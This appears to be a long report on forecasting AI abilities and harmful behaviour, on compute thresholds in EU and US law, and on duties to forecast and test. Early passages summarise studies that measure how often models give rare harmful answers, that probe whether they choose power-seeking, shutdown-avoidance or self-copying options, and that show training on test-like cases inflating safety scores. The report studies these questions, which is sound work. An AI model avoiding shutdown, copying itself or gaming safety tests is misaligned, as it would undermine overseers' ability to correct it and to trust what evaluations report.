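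Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. The tail method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

A specific sentence is only one of many ways to give dangerous instructions. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 requests and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the worst request would succeed more than half the time. Testing full answers is closer to measuring the real risk, but the sampling takes far more computation.

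They also tested behaviour without a hostile user. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling the model to act as a medical or sales assistant, and gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had raised that probability above one half. A model's choice in an artificial question may differ from its behaviour in a real task.

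None of these tests came near the scale of real use. The team checked forecasts for at most 500,000 requests, a number they reached by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so a different random test set can give a noticeably different one.

The method's main assumption is that requests in real use come from the same distribution as those in the test. People who want dangerous information change their approach when a request fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model as it improves. Either change could add requests far worse than any on the fitted line. The team suggests using real requests from a trial release and updating the forecast during deployment, which would help with gradual changes but not with a sudden new form of attack.

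### Does good behaviour carry over?

A test score can also become misleading when developers train on similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic describe training older versions of the company's Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour. Scores on that test improved but results on separate audits did not, so the test alone made the models look much safer than the audits did.

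Some other training did carry over. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, although the test was rather different from the training. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. The content of the training matters as well as its amount, and no scaling law predicts which content will carry over.

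Anthropic's later results were less encouraging. Jack Lindsey wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Abilities can be just as hard to transfer to other tasks. Cheng and colleagues gave a Qwen model and a Gemma model the same mathematics training, and on many tasks outside mathematics one model improved while the other got worse.

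Tests of single models also miss conditions that arise only in large groups of agents. The evaluation organisation METR illustrates this in its August 2026 report on interacting agents. Jones and colleagues' formula for total risk treats every request as independent, so it would not apply to agents that read and act on each other's messages.

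## What a policymaker can rely on

A regulator of advanced AI has to decide which models to examine and when, how much warning to expect, and whether to act before anyone has seen a dangerous ability. Each decision needs a different kind of forecast, and some kinds are much better tested than others.

A regulator choosing which models to examine needs to know only whether a planned model will probably be more capable than most others. A rough ranking is enough for this, and an error that affects every model equally doesn't change the ranking. Training compute provides such a ranking before training starts, though a model trained with less compute can be more capable if it has better data or a better training recipe.

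When to test a model depends on a forecast of how much it will change with a given amount of further training. A regulator who distrusts the forecast can test more often.

To know how much warning they will have, policymakers need a forecast with dates, which adds uncertainty about money, chips and methods to the uncertainty in the curve. Mlodozeniec and Frei's curves disagree about compute by a factor of 14 to 146. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is a difference of 1.6 to 3.1 years, not counting the uncertainty about what the loss implies about abilities.

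Acting before an ability appears is the hardest case, because the regulator needs to know how likely a particular ability or behaviour is to emerge. A good forecast of average performance is little help in estimating that.

### How far researchers have tested each forecast

| Target of the forecast | Evidence | Greatest tested distance | Usual reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far training can be parallelised | The noise scale was within a factor of ten of the critical batch size on most tasks in 2018, but far too low for the OLMo language models | None in compute, because researchers compared the two at the same scale | Modern optimisers, uneven curvature, a badly tuned learning rate |
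| Loss under a fixed recipe | Marin's advance forecast for Delphi was within 0.2% | 333 times the compute (OpenAI reports using runs up to 10,000 times smaller for GPT-4) | A new recipe or data mix, badly tuned pilot runs |
| Average of several benchmarks | The forecast average of eight scores for OLMo 2 was 2.8 points too low | About 200 times the compute | Different training data, scores near chance in small models |
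| One ability | 18 of 46 tasks scaled smoothly in one collection, and a forecast using hints came within 3 points on GSM8K | 1,000 times the compute, with the result already known | Every small model scores near zero, or the score jumps |
| Behaviour in use | Forecasts of rare harmful answers were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases | From at most 1,000 test requests to 90,000, on the same model | Users change their requests, or developers train on the test |
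| A date | For coding agents, one forecast was 6 points too high and another 24 points too low | 11 months | New methods, faster or slower growth in spending |

The figure for the benchmark average comes from the eight OLMo 2 forecasts by Bhagia and colleagues. The forecasts were off by an average of 4.2 points on single benchmarks, but some were too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancelled in the benchmark average. This cancellation doesn't help a regulator who is worried about one ability, such as writing malicious code.

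Predictions have been tested across a 333-fold increase in scale, equal to 3.6 years of growth at fivefold a year, so next year's largest models are well within the tested range of scale. However, their training recipes may differ from those tested, as Marin's did when it changed its recipe after Delphi.

### Compute thresholds in law

The best-known policies built on these forecasts are *compute thresholds*, which impose duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A general-purpose model above it is presumed to match or exceed the most advanced models, and therefore to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

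The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. The Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Amendments in 2026 postponed the Act's rules for many high-risk uses of AI, but the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule (National Law Review).

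An executive order of October 2023 set a US federal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in September 2025, uses the same threshold. It counts pretraining, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and imposes its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

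A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 (10 in its slow scenario, 80 in its fast one) and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules. They warned that hundreds of models could soon qualify.

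The Commission can change the threshold by itself through a delegated act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher one by July 2025. In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

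### Is compute a good filter?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as the best available first filter. A developer can estimate it before training, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. Evasion is hard because a developer who uses less compute usually gets a weaker model. Training cost rises with compute, so the regulatory burden falls on rich companies. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Few organisations could reach 10²⁵ by accident, because it would take about a thousand such chips running for a year.

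Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk. In their scheme, crossing the compute threshold triggers notification and testing, and the test results determine which precautions the developer must keep.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, mainly because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Better data, fine-tuning and extra computation during use all raise a model's abilities without a matching rise in training compute. She also argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can justify a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations over some other number. Companies could also exploit the laws she examined, because those laws did not specify how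 to count operations.

The record of forecasting single abilities supports her second point, and the shifting relation between compute and benchmark scores supports the first. Some of her examples are weaker than they look, because they compare parameter counts. She notes that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. But Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so by the 6ND rule Falcon used only about five times as much compute. The smaller model still performed better with less compute, but compute was a much better guide than parameter count.

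Much of the disagreement about the threshold can be resolved by specifying its purpose. No fixed number can both catch every model above a set level of ability and catch only the most advanced models. If legislators want to catch every model above a set level of ability, they have to lower the threshold as software improves. At gains of tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, a model trained with 10²² FLOP could after three years do what once took 10²⁵. Even at twofold a year, the threshold would have to fall eightfold in that time. If legislators instead want to catch only the most advanced models, and the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they have to raise the threshold 125-fold over the same period.

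*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission co-written by Heim, recommends the second purpose. It proposes using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing the number regularly. Hooker similarly proposes letting the threshold adjust automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index.

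A relative threshold of this kind avoids the hardest forecasts. It assumes only that the largest training runs usually produce the most capable models, so nobody has to predict how much compute a dangerous ability requires. However, it will miss a small model with a specialised dangerous ability, and it ends scrutiny of last year's leading models even if they are still dangerous. Heim and Koessler rely partly on other laws to cover risky models that use little compute.

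Whether a model passes a compute threshold also depends on which computation is counted. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and, apart from one small robotics model, at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. Developers have since begun using much more computation for reinforcement learning. A developer who uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and 1.5 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning passes the European threshold only if both count. Erben and colleagues now recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of the released model, with specific exceptions. This rule includes reinforcement learning but not the computation that a finished model uses to reason at length.

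### If pretraining stops driving progress

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, asks what would happen to these laws if larger pretraining runs were no longer the main source of new abilities. He argues that regulation was unusually easy while pretraining runs were growing, because only a few companies could afford the largest runs, governments could track the chips and electricity they used, and scaling laws roughly predicted what a run would produce. Regulators could focus on those companies and leave everyone else alone.

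If progress came from reasoning methods instead, more companies might reach the frontier by different routes. As a fallback, the European rules let the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities. Caputo doubts that this would be enough. The Commission cannot evaluate every model, so it needs a way to choose which ones to examine, and the compute threshold will probably influence that choice more than its legal status as a mere presumption suggests. The Act also regulates "models", but the danger may increasingly come from systems that combine a model with tools or other models.

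Caputo wrote after several companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest pretraining runs, and he treats the end of the period as likely but not certain. His prediction was partly right. Developers have moved a growing share of compute to reinforcement learning and to reasoning during use, but the largest training runs have continued to grow. Compute therefore still helps identify the leading companies, but it is becoming a worse guide to what their models can do.

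He recommends more transparency, better-equipped regulators, and monitoring of other inputs, including data, the computation used to run models, and new algorithms. These inputs are harder to monitor than chips. For example, an inspector who counts processors would not detect a new algorithm, which a company can describe in a few pages.

### Duties to forecast and to test

European rules also call for companies to make their own forecasts. A provider can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to writing a safety framework that sets out how they assess and limit severe risks. For each major risk, they define measurable tiers of ability, including at least one that the model has not reached.

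They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. This format suits an uncertain forecast, but the forecast combines the two hardest targets in the table above, a single ability and a date.

Several other commitments look ahead:

- Before releasing a model, the company describes how it plans to develop it over the next six months and how future models may differ in ability.
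- When it reviews its framework, it considers how it expects to build and release models over the next 12 months.
- When it judges whether a risk is acceptable, it adds a safety margin that allows for later gains in ability and for the past accuracy of similar assessments.
- If it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, it must take measures before going ahead.

Forecasts of compute, data and algorithmic efficiency also appear in the code, but only as examples of methods a company might use to gather information.

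Signatories also run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose and justify, such as amounts of training compute, dates, stages of development or changes in who has access. Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, required a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and OpenAI's first, from December 2023, after every twofold increase. Both companies have since revised their frameworks. A 90-day run at constant speed uses a quarter of its compute by day 23. Under a fourfold rule, the next test could be 67 days later, at the end of the run. A twofold rule adds one on day 45. Triggers based on multiples of compute leave the longest gap when the model is most capable, so it is useful to also limit the number of days between tests.

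*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined companies' safety frameworks in late 2025 and gave them a median score of 18% against its criteria. A company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall with known methods.

### Who holds the data

A company bases its estimate of when it will reach the next tier partly on pilot runs that governments mostly do not see. Erben and colleagues found that, among the makers of reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. Much of their advice to the Commission came from general lessons and informal conversations with company staff. Under the code, the AI Office receives a description of each model and its evaluation results, which show what the current model can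 do. To judge a forecast about the next model, its staff would also need the losses and scores from the pilot runs and the date of the forecast.

Pre-registration would be the easiest improvement. Before a large run, the company would file its forecast with the regulator, along with the planned compute, the text or benchmark for testing it, a range for the result and a scoring rule. The AI Act already protects confidential information sent to the AI Office, so competitors would not have to learn the company's plans. The timing fits existing law. Under the Commission's guidelines, as quoted by PPC Land, providers are to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, which can happen while they are still planning the run. Erben and colleagues suggest notification when the company commits resources to pretraining.

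The scoring rule has to discourage very wide ranges. One standard rule for a 90% range, the interval score, adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and a lower score is better. Li and Liu's range for the final loss of Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, from 1.850 to 2.455, would score at least 0.605, its width. A range from 2.00 to 2.10 that missed the result by 0.02 would score better, at 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50.

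Pre-registration has limits, though. Companies change large runs midway, as Marin did, and can then blame the changes for a missed forecast. A track record also builds slowly. If a company's 90% ranges contain the result only half the time, there is still a one-in-eight chance that three in a row will contain it. Fines for inaccurate forecasts would mostly encourage vague ones. A regulator would do better to base the safety margin on a company's past errors, so that companies with good records could use smaller margins.

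Disclosing the pilot results would allow independent checks. Czech and colleagues were able to check the fit to the Llama 3 pilots using only Meta's published chart. With complete results, a regulator could fit several curves and see how much their predictions differ. But pilot runs contain some of a company's most valuable secrets, and a leak would help its competitors catch up. A company could also leave out runs that don't fit the trend, so the regulator would need a list of every run above a certain size, including failed runs.

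Staffing would also be a problem. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The drafting experts had called for 100 people, and for a separate unit to follow technical trends, because no one at the AI Office was responsible for tracking frontier AI.

Tests during training measure the model itself, so they depend less on extrapolation and are the best protection against an ability that appears suddenly. They can still underestimate the final model, because a copy saved halfway has not yet benefited from the lower learning rate at the end of the run or from post-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. A careful tester therefore gives the saved copy some post-training before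 testing it, which takes time and chips, and leaves a margin for what the final version will gain.

### Acting on a range

Even with all this information, the regulator will have several plausible curves. Using only the middle one ignores what matters most for a decision, the chance that another curve is right. Suppose that three curves fit the pilot runs equally well and predict that a dangerous ability will appear at 5 × 10²⁵, 5 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A company plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the middle curve, the model will not have the ability, but if the regulator gives the curves equal weight, there is a one in three chance that it will.

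Whether that is high enough to act on depends on the costs. If a precaution costs c and would prevent a harm of size m, it is worth taking when the probability of the harm is greater than c/m. With invented costs, where the harm is 100:

| Precaution | Cost | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tests during training | 1 | 1% |
| Release to a small group first | 10 | 10% |
| Stopping the run | 50 | 50% |

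At a probability of 33%, the regulator should require the extra tests and the limited release but let the run continue. If a precaution would prevent only half of the harm, the probability needed to justify it doubles, but the regulator's decision here stays the same.

The weights on the curves are a matter of judgement, because a search for extreme curves shows which are possible but not how likely each one is. All the curves assume that the training recipe stays the same, so the regulator should set aside some probability for a change in the recipe. This is a reason to take precautions that impose little burden early, even when the ability is some way off on every curve.

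False alarms delay useful products, take up scarce experts' time and hurt smaller companies most. If they happen often, companies and officials may stop taking warnings seriously. False alarms would be common because most models will not have any given dangerous ability. If 5 models in 100 have it, and a forecast correctly flags 90% of those but also flags 20% of the rest, it will raise about 24 alarms, of which 19 will be false.

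A regulator can usually correct a false alarm. Heim and Koessler would allow precautions to start when a model crosses the compute threshold, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. In the example, further tests on the 24 flagged models would clear most of them within weeks. A missed ability is harder to correct, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but not one whose parameters people have already downloaded. The case for testing before release is therefore strongest for open models.
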